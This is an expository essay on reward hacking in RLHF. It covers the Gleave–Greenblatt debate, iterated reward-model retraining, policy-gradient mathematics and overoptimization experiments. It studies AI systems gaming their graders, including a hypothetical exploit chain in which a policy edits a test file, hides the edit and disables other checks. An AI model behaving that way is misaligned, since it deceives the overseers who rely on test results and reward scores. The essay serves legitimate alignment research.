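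A commenter under Millidge's post made a similar objection. Millidge had argued that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best-scoring answer, while an amortized one only models its data perfectly. The commenter replied that developers training a reinforcement learning agent would use most of the extra computing power to gather more experience. With unlimited experience, the data would contain every outcome that the agent's exploration doesn't rule out, including the unwanted ones that a direct search would have found, and the amortized agent would learn to produce those as well. To prevent this, someone would have to remove them from the data, which the commenter suspected would be as hard as removing them from a search.

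I think comparing training to argmax search is fair in the limit but too pessimistic for training that stops, because early on the policy may have produced only a few mild exploits. Trainers still have to keep checking for exploits, since every update changes what the policy will produce next.

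## The view that the pressure is real but limited if the grader is kept up to date

If exploits emerge gradually during training, developers may have time to correct the grader between exploits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended ordinary training on these grounds in the comments under FAR AI's 2023 post. Greenblatt accepted Gleave's premise that a policy trained against a reward model will learn to exploit it, but argued that the reward model only has to be roughly right, on average, about what the current policy produces, rather than withstand every possible input. In Greenblatt's view, people can keep it that accurate by supplying new judgments often enough.

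Gleave had already accepted in the post that fresh human feedback helps, but warned that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which happens faster.

### The retraining loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. In offline training the comparisons stop there. In online training people go on comparing answers from the policy as it changes, which produces a loop:

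1. Training raises the policy's score, and at some point the policy starts to produce an exploit, such as opening every answer with praise for the question.
2. The exploit spreads, so it turns up in the pairs that people compare. They prefer the answers without it.
3. Developers retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and praise stops earning a high score.
4. Further updates make praise less common. Training continues until the policy comes across another error.

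Alternating between training the policy and correcting the grader directs people's attention to the errors that matter, a protection that argmax search would lack. The more an exploit raises the reward, the faster it spreads and the sooner somebody sees it, while an error about outputs that the policy never produces does no harm.

Gleave at first thought Greenblatt meant that enough rounds would produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt replied that the reward model might never become robust, and that enough optimization would break any given version of it. Each batch of judgments only makes it safe to optimize a little further. Gleave accepted this, reasoning that the policy is the end product, so the reward model's flaws don't matter once it has helped produce a good policy.

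On this view, a fragile reward model mainly makes training more expensive. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a training run takes 10,000 updates. If each correction holds for 500 updates before the policy finds the next exploit, the run needs 20 rounds of feedback, and if each holds for only 50, it needs 200. Greenblatt therefore described poor robustness as poor sample efficiency, meaning that developers need more human judgments for the same improvement. They have a commercial reason to reduce that number. A KL penalty also helps, because it slows the policy's drift away from outputs that people have already judged.

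### Why old comparisons go stale

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the idea of local accuracy a mathematical form. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average prediction error of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of answers from the policy at update i. Offline training looks for the weights θ° that minimize L₁, the error on the starting policy's answers. But update i needs the weights θ* that minimize Lᵢ, and by definition

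Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*).

If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the gap can remain even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, because the best approximation for one set of answers is generally not the best for another.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to narrow the gap without collecting new data. They periodically retrained the reward model, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. In a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for people (a "gold model"). But the method also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from a more recent policy. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached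 71.7%, so only about a third of the gain came from the retrained reward models. Reweighting also can't correct a reward model for an exploit that appears in none of the old pairs. Greenblatt's loop needs new judgments to do that.

### How much feedback the loop needs

Gleave came to agree that the problem with ordinary RLHF is mostly one of sample efficiency. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. But Gleave thought training could require an enormous number of judgments, because the number needed might grow exponentially rather than linearly.

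Suppose, for illustration, that 20 surface tricks can each raise an answer's score, and that an answer can contain any combination of them. If the reward model learns from a few marked examples that a trick is worthless wherever it appears, people have to teach it about only 20 tricks. If it learns only about the exact combinations people have marked, they have to teach it about 2²⁰ combinations, or roughly a million. In that case, Gleave observed, developers might as well drop the reward model and train on human judgments directly. People only need to mark the combinations that the policy reaches, but there may still be a great many of these if the policy can always switch to an unmarked one.

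Greenblatt pointed out that RLHF was already commercially popular and seemed to need less feedback as models grew. Gleave suspected this was because RLHF had mostly drawn out skills the models had already learned from human text. Teaching a skill beyond that text would require much longer training, and developers collect as little fresh feedback as they can because gathering it is a nuisance.

Some theoretical work suggests that the need for exponentially many comparisons can come from the algorithm rather than the task. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), earlier online methods work well only when the range of rewards is small, but the number of comparisons a new method needs grows only polynomially with that range. A comparison carries little information when one answer is far better than the other, because people will nearly always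 pick the better one. However, this result is about the size of the rewards and doesn't address the number of exploits.

Gleave also cited experience with adversarial training, in which developers deliberately attack a model and train it on the successful attacks. This had made models harder to attack but still left them vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why RLHF, which does something similar as a side effect, should do better. FAR AI later tested adversarial training in Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Given a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against, and the final one beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, won 81% of its games against that defender at one search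 setting. Most of the successful attacks were variants of a single trick, and human players found the differences easy to handle.

That is the poor generalization Gleave feared. But Go is a harder test than the one Greenblatt's loop has to pass, because the attacker could train indefinitely against a frozen defender. Developers can retrain a reward model before the policy has trained against it for that long.

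Adversarial training has worked better for reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model and attacked again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and a policy could train against the retrained reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. A different attack might still have succeeded, as in Go.

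The same experiments show how much ordinary training differs from a deliberate attack. On all 128 prompts, the attacker found an answer that the reward model ranked above one the gold model preferred, using the most promising of four attempts per prompt. A policy trained only to score well, for three times longer than was beneficial, did so on about 8% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can therefore find exploits almost every time when it is rewarded for finding them, but rewarding high scores alone pushed the policy towards them much less reliably.

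Larger models may also benefit more from each correction. FAR AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reported that language models became clearly more robust with size when their training included attacks, but improved little when it did not. This gives mild support to Greenblatt's loop, which trains the reward model on exploits.

### Experiments with repeated retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A gold model with seven billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model, with as few as 70 million parameters, on those choices. They then trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every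 version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances for policies that were reset to the starting point each round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization (a rising reward-model score with falling quality) remained under every design. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did best, which suggests that old comparisons are worth keeping even after the policy has changed.

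Restarting the policy in each round worked better than continuing with the latest one. A policy that carried on after overoptimizing often failed to recover, even with a corrected reward model, and in one such design the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gleave raised a similar worry in 2023. If a mistaken reward strengthens some part of the network that works against the designers, later corrections might remove it or might only make it better at fooling them. Greenblatt, however, expected the effects of a hacked reward model to be mostly harmless and easy to notice. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to long training, which had made the policy's outputs too uniform for further learning.

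Gleave had proposed, as a remedy, rolling the policy back to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and training it again. The restarts are a version of this, and their success counts in its favour, but they also lose any benefit of the discarded training. However, the experiment left 6,000 steps between corrections, while Greenblatt's argument depends on frequent feedback.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe a faster loop in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Every five steps, a second language model searched 32 recent replies for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add a penalty for one of them. A third model checked every new reply against the list of penalised habits,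 and each match lowered the reply's score by half a point.

Without penalties, the score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% in the run without penalties, and grew the same way in the other run until a penalty covered that opening. The most common habits never vanished completely. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, so the benchmark scores are not a fully independent check.

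Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model just once. They took the exploits from the first run, built about 15,000 new comparisons that marked them as worse, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against the corrected model hacked it again, mostly through different exploits. This strongly supports Greenblatt's emphasis on timing, because small corrections during training did much better than a large one-off correction of known exploits, which failed.

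Frequent updates can also greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with simulated raters and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They asked the raters to compare the pairs of answers on which the outputs of an ensemble of small networks differed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched offline training on 200,000. They extrapolated that the saving would be a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

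However, up-to-date feedback alone was not enough. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. This fix changes the policy's updates but not the reward model, so exploits of the reward model may not have caused the collapse.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

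Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimization (DPO), then a new method, should remove the problem altogether. DPO has no separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[πθ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[πθ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π₀ is the starting policy, β sets how strongly training holds the policy to it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The policy never receives a score for a new output, so there is no separate network for it to exploit.

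Gleave suspected that DPO only hides the problem, because it derives from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. The formula partly supports this. Each β log ratio acts as a reward, so the policy is also its own reward model. The loss also compares only the two answers in each pair, and it can fall while probability moves to answers nobody compared.

Dropping the reward model has not removed the need for fresh feedback. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO got worse with longer training on a fixed set of comparisons. With a one-billion-parameter policy, DPO's summaries won 43.7% of the time, against 62.9% for ordinary RLHF, although DPO beat RLHF with a larger policy. The best method Asghari and colleagues found without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method with one. A reward model can apply what it learned from one comparison to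 thousands of new answers, and developers lose that advantage when they train on the comparisons alone.

### Errors that the raters share

Greenblatt made a large exception from the start for cases where the people giving feedback are fooled. If they prefer a confident wrong answer, the loop fails at its second step. Retraining then makes the reward model better at predicting the raters' mistake. Neither collecting more comparisons from the same raters nor dropping the reward model helps, because the mistake is in the comparisons.

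Reliable automatic checks can replace raters on some tasks. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model alongside the policy, using rules that identify correct answers with high precision, and this reduced reward hacking. Many tasks have no such rules, and Gleave expected the loop to stop working when outputs become too complex for people to judge. Developers hope to use AI systems to help people judge such outputs, and Greenblatt thought a similar argument would cover those schemes. Gleave disagreed, because an exploit that fools both the person and the assistant produces no correction. Gleave raised the possibility of training the assistant to answer "I don't know" when it encounters an exploit and pass the case on for closer examination, but the assistant would have to recognize exploits, which is an unsolved problem.

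The experiments on repeated retraining provide little evidence about this exception. Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. each used the same simulated rater to give feedback and to measure results, so an answer that fooled the rater would have counted as an improvement.

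## How the mathematics of policy gradients compares with argmax

If all the raters share an error, nobody corrects it, so a policy can keep training against it until the run ends. Whether the policy then produces the output that argmax search would have picked depends on how long it trains and how often it produced the exploit at the start. Both effects have exact formulas in a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite set of possible outputs, a fixed grader, and a policy that is a table with a separate number for each output.

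### Training as reweighting

Let r(a) be the grader's score for output a, and π(a) the probability that the policy gives it. The number in the table for output a is its logit, θₐ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / (the sum of exp(θ) over all outputs)

The average score is b = Σ π(a) r(a), which also served as the baseline in REINFORCE. Moving the logits in the direction that raises b fastest gives the ordinary policy gradient:

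dθₐ/dt = π(a) (r(a) − b)

Here t is training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities, not the logits. For a table, this cancels the factor π(a):

dθₐ/dt = r(a) − b

To see what happens to the probabilities, take the logarithm of the softmax formula and differentiate it. The logarithm of π(a) grows at the rate of its own logit minus the average rate over all outputs. That average is zero, because b is the average of r. Therefore

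dπ(a)/dt = π(a) (r(a) − b)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how types in a population spread in proportion to their fitness advantage. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out the connection in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and describe ordinary gradient training as a warped version of the same process.

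The equation is easy to solve. For any two outputs, b cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at a constant rate equal to the difference in their scores. So

πₜ(a) = π₀(a) exp(t r(a)) / Zₜ

where π₀ is the starting policy and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Both sides of the dispute are right about part of this formula. As t grows without limit, the exponential outweighs any difference in starting probability, and the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring output, as argmax search does. (Outputs tied for the highest score keep their starting ratio.) But at any finite t, each output's probability still depends on its starting probability, and an output that starts at zero stays at zero.

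Real training uses discrete updates, but this changes little. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that each natural-gradient update to a tabular policy multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result also covers tasks with many steps, though there the advantages change as the policy does.

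### What a KL penalty does to the formula

With a KL penalty of strength β, training looks for the distribution μ that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Define π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z. A little rearranging then gives

Σ μ(a) r(a) − β KL(μ‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(μ‖π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on μ. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when μ = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the same proof for any finite set.

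This is the earlier formula with t = 1/β. Training without a penalty passes through π* at time 1/β and keeps going, while training with the penalty converges to it. Stopping early, at time 1/β, therefore gives the same policy as adding the penalty in this setting. The two methods seem fairly similar in practice too. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy reaches a given KL divergence.

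*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes's rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the scores as evidence. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead in score counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. A grader error that favors an exploit is then very strong false evidence, but the exploit becomes likely under the trained policy only if its prior probability is high enough.

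### An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million

Suppose an exploit starts with probability 10⁻⁶ and scores exactly one point more than every other output. Its odds at time t are about 10⁻⁶ × eᵗ, and they reach 1 to 1 at t = ln(10⁶), or about 13.8.

With a penalty of β = 0.1, training settles at t = 10, where the odds of the exploit are 0.022 and the policy gives it about 2% of the time. Halving the penalty to 0.05 moves the end point to t = 20, where the odds are 485 to 1 and the policy gives the exploit 99.8% of the time. The exploit becomes more likely than not when β falls below about 0.072. To keep β above that threshold, a developer would have to know how rare the worst exploit is and how much the grader overrates it, which developers generally don't know in advance.

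*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling for image generators, notes that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was before training. At β = 0.1, an exploit that starts with a probability of 10⁻¹² can therefore end no higher than about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This limit disappears if scores have no maximum. An exploit that leads by ten points instead of one reaches even odds in a tenth of the training time, which is why graders with rare but enormous errors are much more dangerous.

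The example is also harsh, because the policy has no honest way to improve. If we add an honest solution that starts with a probability of 1% and scores 0.9 points above the mediocre outputs, it overtakes them at about t = 5. The exploit scores only 0.1 points higher than the honest solution, so it doesn't overtake it until about t = 92. At β = 0.05, where the exploit previously took over almost completely, the policy now produces it less than 0.1% of the time. Between t = 5 and t = 92 the policy mostly produces the honest solution, whereas argmax search would have picked the exploit at once. The view that the pressure is real but limited relies on such a period, and its length depends on whether good work can score nearly as well as cheating.

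### The ordinary gradient is much slower with rare outputs

Under the ordinary policy gradient, the logit of a rare output grows in proportion to its probability. Call the exploit's probability p and treat everything else as a single output that scores one point less. The exploit's logit rises at rate p(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, its growth rate is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p comes from how often the policy samples the exploit. The other arises because a given rise in the logit adds less to a small probability than to a moderate one. Starting from probability p, reaching even odds takes a time of about 1/(2p), or 500,000 for the one-in-a-million exploit, compared with 13.8 under the natural gradient. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many outputs with their own logits, the time is closer to 1/p,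 or a million for this exploit.

*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) includes a related result. For some problems with K possible actions, all equally likely at first, gradient ascent on a softmax policy needs at least a number of updates proportional to K to leave a poor region.

Competition from other outputs can lengthen the delay. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran the exact ordinary gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could represent an exploit, an honest solution and a failed attempt. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to always choosing the first action after 100 updates. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy moved towards the second action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. From that second starting point,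 the natural gradient with the same learning rate would have made the first action more likely than the second after about 40 updates.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains how the policy gets stuck. Failed attempts pull the average score down, so the honest solution still scores above average even when the policy nearly always gives it. Because its probability is so high, its logit grows at nearly the full rate for its advantage, while the best action's logit grows slowly because that action's probability is tiny. Mei and Osband study a modified gradient, introduced in earlier work by Osband, that shrinks the contribution of rare bad actions. For a limiting version, they prove a bound on the escape time that is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the dominant action's starting probability to the best action's, and inversely proportional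 to the combined starting probability of all actions except the dominant one. The ordinary gradient can take exponentially long. The modification is meant to help policies find better solutions sooner, but if the best-scoring action is an exploit, it also brings training closer to argmax search.

The delay can make a policy look safe when further training would lead it to hack the reward. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, a policy can either do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a hack that always gets the reward. When the two start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. When the hack starts out less likely, the policy first learns to do the task faithfully, and a developer who stopped training at that point would see nothing wrong. With enough further training, the policy switches to the hack.

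The picture is more hopeful for ties, such as when a fake program and an honest one both pass every test. Under the natural gradient, the two programs keep their starting ratio. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the ordinary gradient, if two options tie for best, the one that starts out more likely keeps gaining on the other throughout training. So if the policy initially writes more honest solutions than fakes, training makes the fakes rarer relative to honest solutions, without any change to the grader. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the rarer option eventually disappears.

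It is not entirely clear which gradient describes language model training. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei et al., 2021) describes the natural gradient as the method underlying PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models. But PPO only approximates the natural gradient, and language models are neural networks, not the tabular policies that the formulas assume. The two formulas are best treated as a fast and a slow reference case.

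### Exploits that never turn up in a sample

So far the gradients have been exact, so every output contributes to every update in proportion to its probability. Real training estimates the gradient from samples. Suppose a run draws ten million outputs, say in 10,000 batches of 1,000. If they all came from the starting policy, an exploit with probability 10⁻⁶ would appear about ten times. One with probability 10⁻¹² would have about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing at all, whereas argmax search would select either exploit if it had the highest reward.

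The table compares these effects for an exploit that leads by one point, with everything else treated as a single output.

| Starting probability | Time to even odds, natural gradient | Time to even odds, ordinary gradient | Expected appearances in 10⁷ starting samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 2.2 | 6.6 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 506 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 500,000 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.00001 |

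For the rarest exploits, the last column matters more than the second, because a training run can't follow the natural gradient to an exploit that it hasn't sampled. The second column alone understates how well rarity protects against these exploits, since squaring the rarity only doubles the time.

Sampling also makes the result depend on luck. When Geodesic repeated the simulations with small batches, some runs sampled the hack early and learned it, even from starting points where the exact gradient would have led to the faithful solution after the same amount of training. Other runs learned the faithful solution where the exact gradient would have led to the hack. So if a developer trains a policy once and finds no exploit, a second run could still produce one.

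Agarwal and colleagues describe an extreme case, a chain of states in which the agent gets a reward only at the far end. If there are four actions at each of 20 steps and only one is right, a policy that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10¹² attempts. Nearly every sample then has a reward of zero, so the estimated gradient is zero. The exact gradient is hardly more useful, because it shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

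Partial rewards change this completely. Suppose that an exploit takes three steps, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴ given the one before. A policy might learn to edit a test file, then to hide the edit, then to do both in a way that also disables the other checks. The whole sequence has a starting probability of 10⁻¹². If only the complete sequence raises the score, ten million samples will almost certainly miss it. Now suppose that each step raises the score by a third of a point:

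1. The first step appears about 1,000 times in ten million samples. Updates reinforce it until the policy takes it nearly every time.
2. The second step had a probability of 10⁻⁴ given the first, so it now appears about once in 10,000 samples. The updates reinforce it in turn.
3. The third step becomes just as accessible once the second is common.

Thirty million samples are plenty for all three steps, whereas finding the whole sequence at once would take around a trillion. Partial rewards make this difference because they determine which outputs the policy samples next. The exact natural gradient does not capture this effect. Its formula depends only on an output's starting probability and total score, so the complete exploit would reach even odds with the ordinary outputs at t = 27.6 whether or not the earlier steps earned any reward.

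So a low starting probability protects against an exploit that stands alone much better than against one that a series of smaller exploits leads up to. The starting probability of the final exploit tells a developer rather little without some idea of what lies on the way to it. (A later section covers how often real starting models produce exploits.)

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

According to several theorems, policy gradients eventually find the best-scoring policy, but these theorems don't by themselves prove that training is a form of argmax search. They concern a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and picks an action in each, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word.

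Agarwal and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax policy gradient converges to the best possible value in every state as the number of updates goes to infinity. They assumed

- a finite table with a separate parameter for every state and action,
- exact gradients,
- a starting distribution that gives every state some probability, and
- a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8.

The convergence result relies heavily on the third assumption, that training sometimes starts the agent in every state, including states it would never reach by itself. For a language model, that would mean starting some training episodes partway through every conceivable text, even texts one word short of an exploit. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence holds without this assumption.

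Their theorem says nothing about speed, which Mei and colleagues added a year later. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best reward after t updates (here t counts updates) is at most

1 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. For the one-in-a-million exploit, c is 10⁻⁶, so the bound says nothing until t has passed 10¹². The bound is very loose here, since the exploit would reach even odds after about 1.25 million updates. Mei and colleagues also proved that the 1/t rate itself can't be improved, apart from the constant.

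The same paper covers a common alternative to the KL penalty, an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. With a bonus of strength τ, training converges to probabilities proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), and does so much faster than 1/t. The bonus prevents the policy from settling on a single output, but it doesn't keep the policy close to where it started, because the formula doesn't depend on the starting policy. In the two-output example, the exploit's probability rises from one in a million to 99.995% with an entropy bonus of 0.1, but only to 2% with a KL penalty of 0.1.

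How bad the constant can get was unclear until Li and colleagues constructed a problem on which softmax policy gradient is hopelessly slow. Each state has at most three actions, the gradients are exact, and both the starting states and the starting policy are uniform, so the policy isn't badly placed at the beginning. For γ above 0.96, a step size η below (1 − γ)²/5 and a large enough number of states |S|, bringing the average shortfall in value down to 0.07 takes at least

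(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The problem is essentially a long chain in which the policy can't learn the right action in one state before it has learned the right ones further along. The time needed for each state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. If one state took 1,000 updates, the next few in that sequence would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

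The natural gradient avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues showed that, from a uniform starting policy and with a large enough step size, it gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 200,000 updates. In their proof, the starting policy affects the bound only through its KL divergence from the best policy, which is again the logarithm of the rarity.

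Together, these results are limited evidence about whether training will find exploits. The convergence theorems show that nothing in the update rule prevents training from reaching the best-scoring policy, even if that policy is an exploit. But they assume exact gradients and full coverage of the states, which no language model's training has. The slow case shows that convergence can take impractically long even when both conditions hold. But that problem was specially constructed, and the same slowness would hinder a rare honest solution as much as a rare exploit. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains the slowness in both cases: progress nearly stops when the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero.

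### What changes when outputs share weights

In a table, the policy can become more likely to give one output without any other output gaining on the rest. In a neural network, the same weights produce every logit. Write yₐ for the logit that the network gives output a. To a first approximation, one ordinary gradient update with learning rate α changes it by

Δyₐ ≈ α Σ K(a, c) π(c) (r(c) − b), summed over every output c

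where K(a, c) is the dot product of the gradients of yₐ and y_c with respect to the weights. It measures how much a weight change that raises one logit also raises the other. For a table, K is 1 when a and c are the same output and 0 otherwise, which gives back the ordinary gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a version for networks that drops the factor π(c), as the natural gradient does, but the overlaps between outputs remain.

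An exploit the policy has never sampled can therefore gain probability when something similar is rewarded. Suppose a mild exploit rises from 0.1% to 50%, which takes a gain of 6.9 in its logit relative to unaffected outputs. If a more serious exploit gains half as much because of the overlap, it becomes about 32 times as likely relative to those outputs, even though it was never sampled or scored. Overlaps can also be negative, so training on good answers might suppress exploits the policy has never tried. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which kind is more common, because that depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar.

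Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated one such overlap. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half of the time. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, only on prompts labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B, where the questions were the same, fell from 40% to zero. In a tabular policy, which has separate entries for each prompt, training on A would not have changed the entries for B. Because the researchers deliberately built in the two characters, the experiment shows that shared weights can have this effect, but not whether they usually do.

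Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation that holds for shared weights as well as for tables. Let s be 1 for outputs with some trait, such as being an exploit, and 0 for the rest. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in how common the trait is = Cov(ω, s)

with the covariance taken over the policy's outputs before the update. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a small natural-gradient step on a table, ω is 1 plus a small multiple of (r − b), so exploits become more common exactly when they score above average. In a network, ω also reflects what happened to similar outputs. If no output has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, though a softmax policy gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

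The equation was tested on a language model with half a billion parameters, using arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every suggestion in a separate test where all of them were wrong. The equation tracked this change closely. The grader made no mistakes here, so the model was not exploiting one. But a behavior that exploits a grader's error could spread in the same way, from prompts where it earned reward to prompts where it never had.

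Being shared across environments can also make up for a strategy's low starting probability. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which one rare strategy works in many training environments, while the common strategies are each specific to one environment. The rare strategy can win if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is initially, the more variety it needs.

The convergence guarantees also become weaker. The modified gradient provably reaches the best policy when the policy is tabular, but Mei and Osband found a counterexample in which it can get stuck at a worse policy when two states share parameters. When they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, the modified gradient still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

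For policies with shared parameters, Agarwal and colleagues could no longer guarantee that training finds the best policy. Instead, they bounded how far the trained policy can fall short of any chosen alternative. Part of the bound shrinks with more updates and samples, but another part, the transfer error, may not. This is the error that a model of action values, fitted to situations the current policy encounters, makes in situations the alternative would encounter. Suppose the alternative is a policy that always exploits the grader. If its exploits resemble what the current policy already does, the transfer error may be small, and the theorem then implies that training will score nearly as well as the exploiting policy or better. If the exploits are unlike anything the policy has tried, the error may be large, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find them.

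## Experiments that optimize the same grader by different methods

The theorems do not establish how many exploits real training finds, or whether a search would find the same ones. Researchers have studied both questions by optimizing one fixed, imperfect grader with different methods.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on one proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the founding experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimized against these proxies with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

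Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score fits these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The values of α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α measures how much real improvement the proxy offers, and β measures how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

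The two curves imply that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

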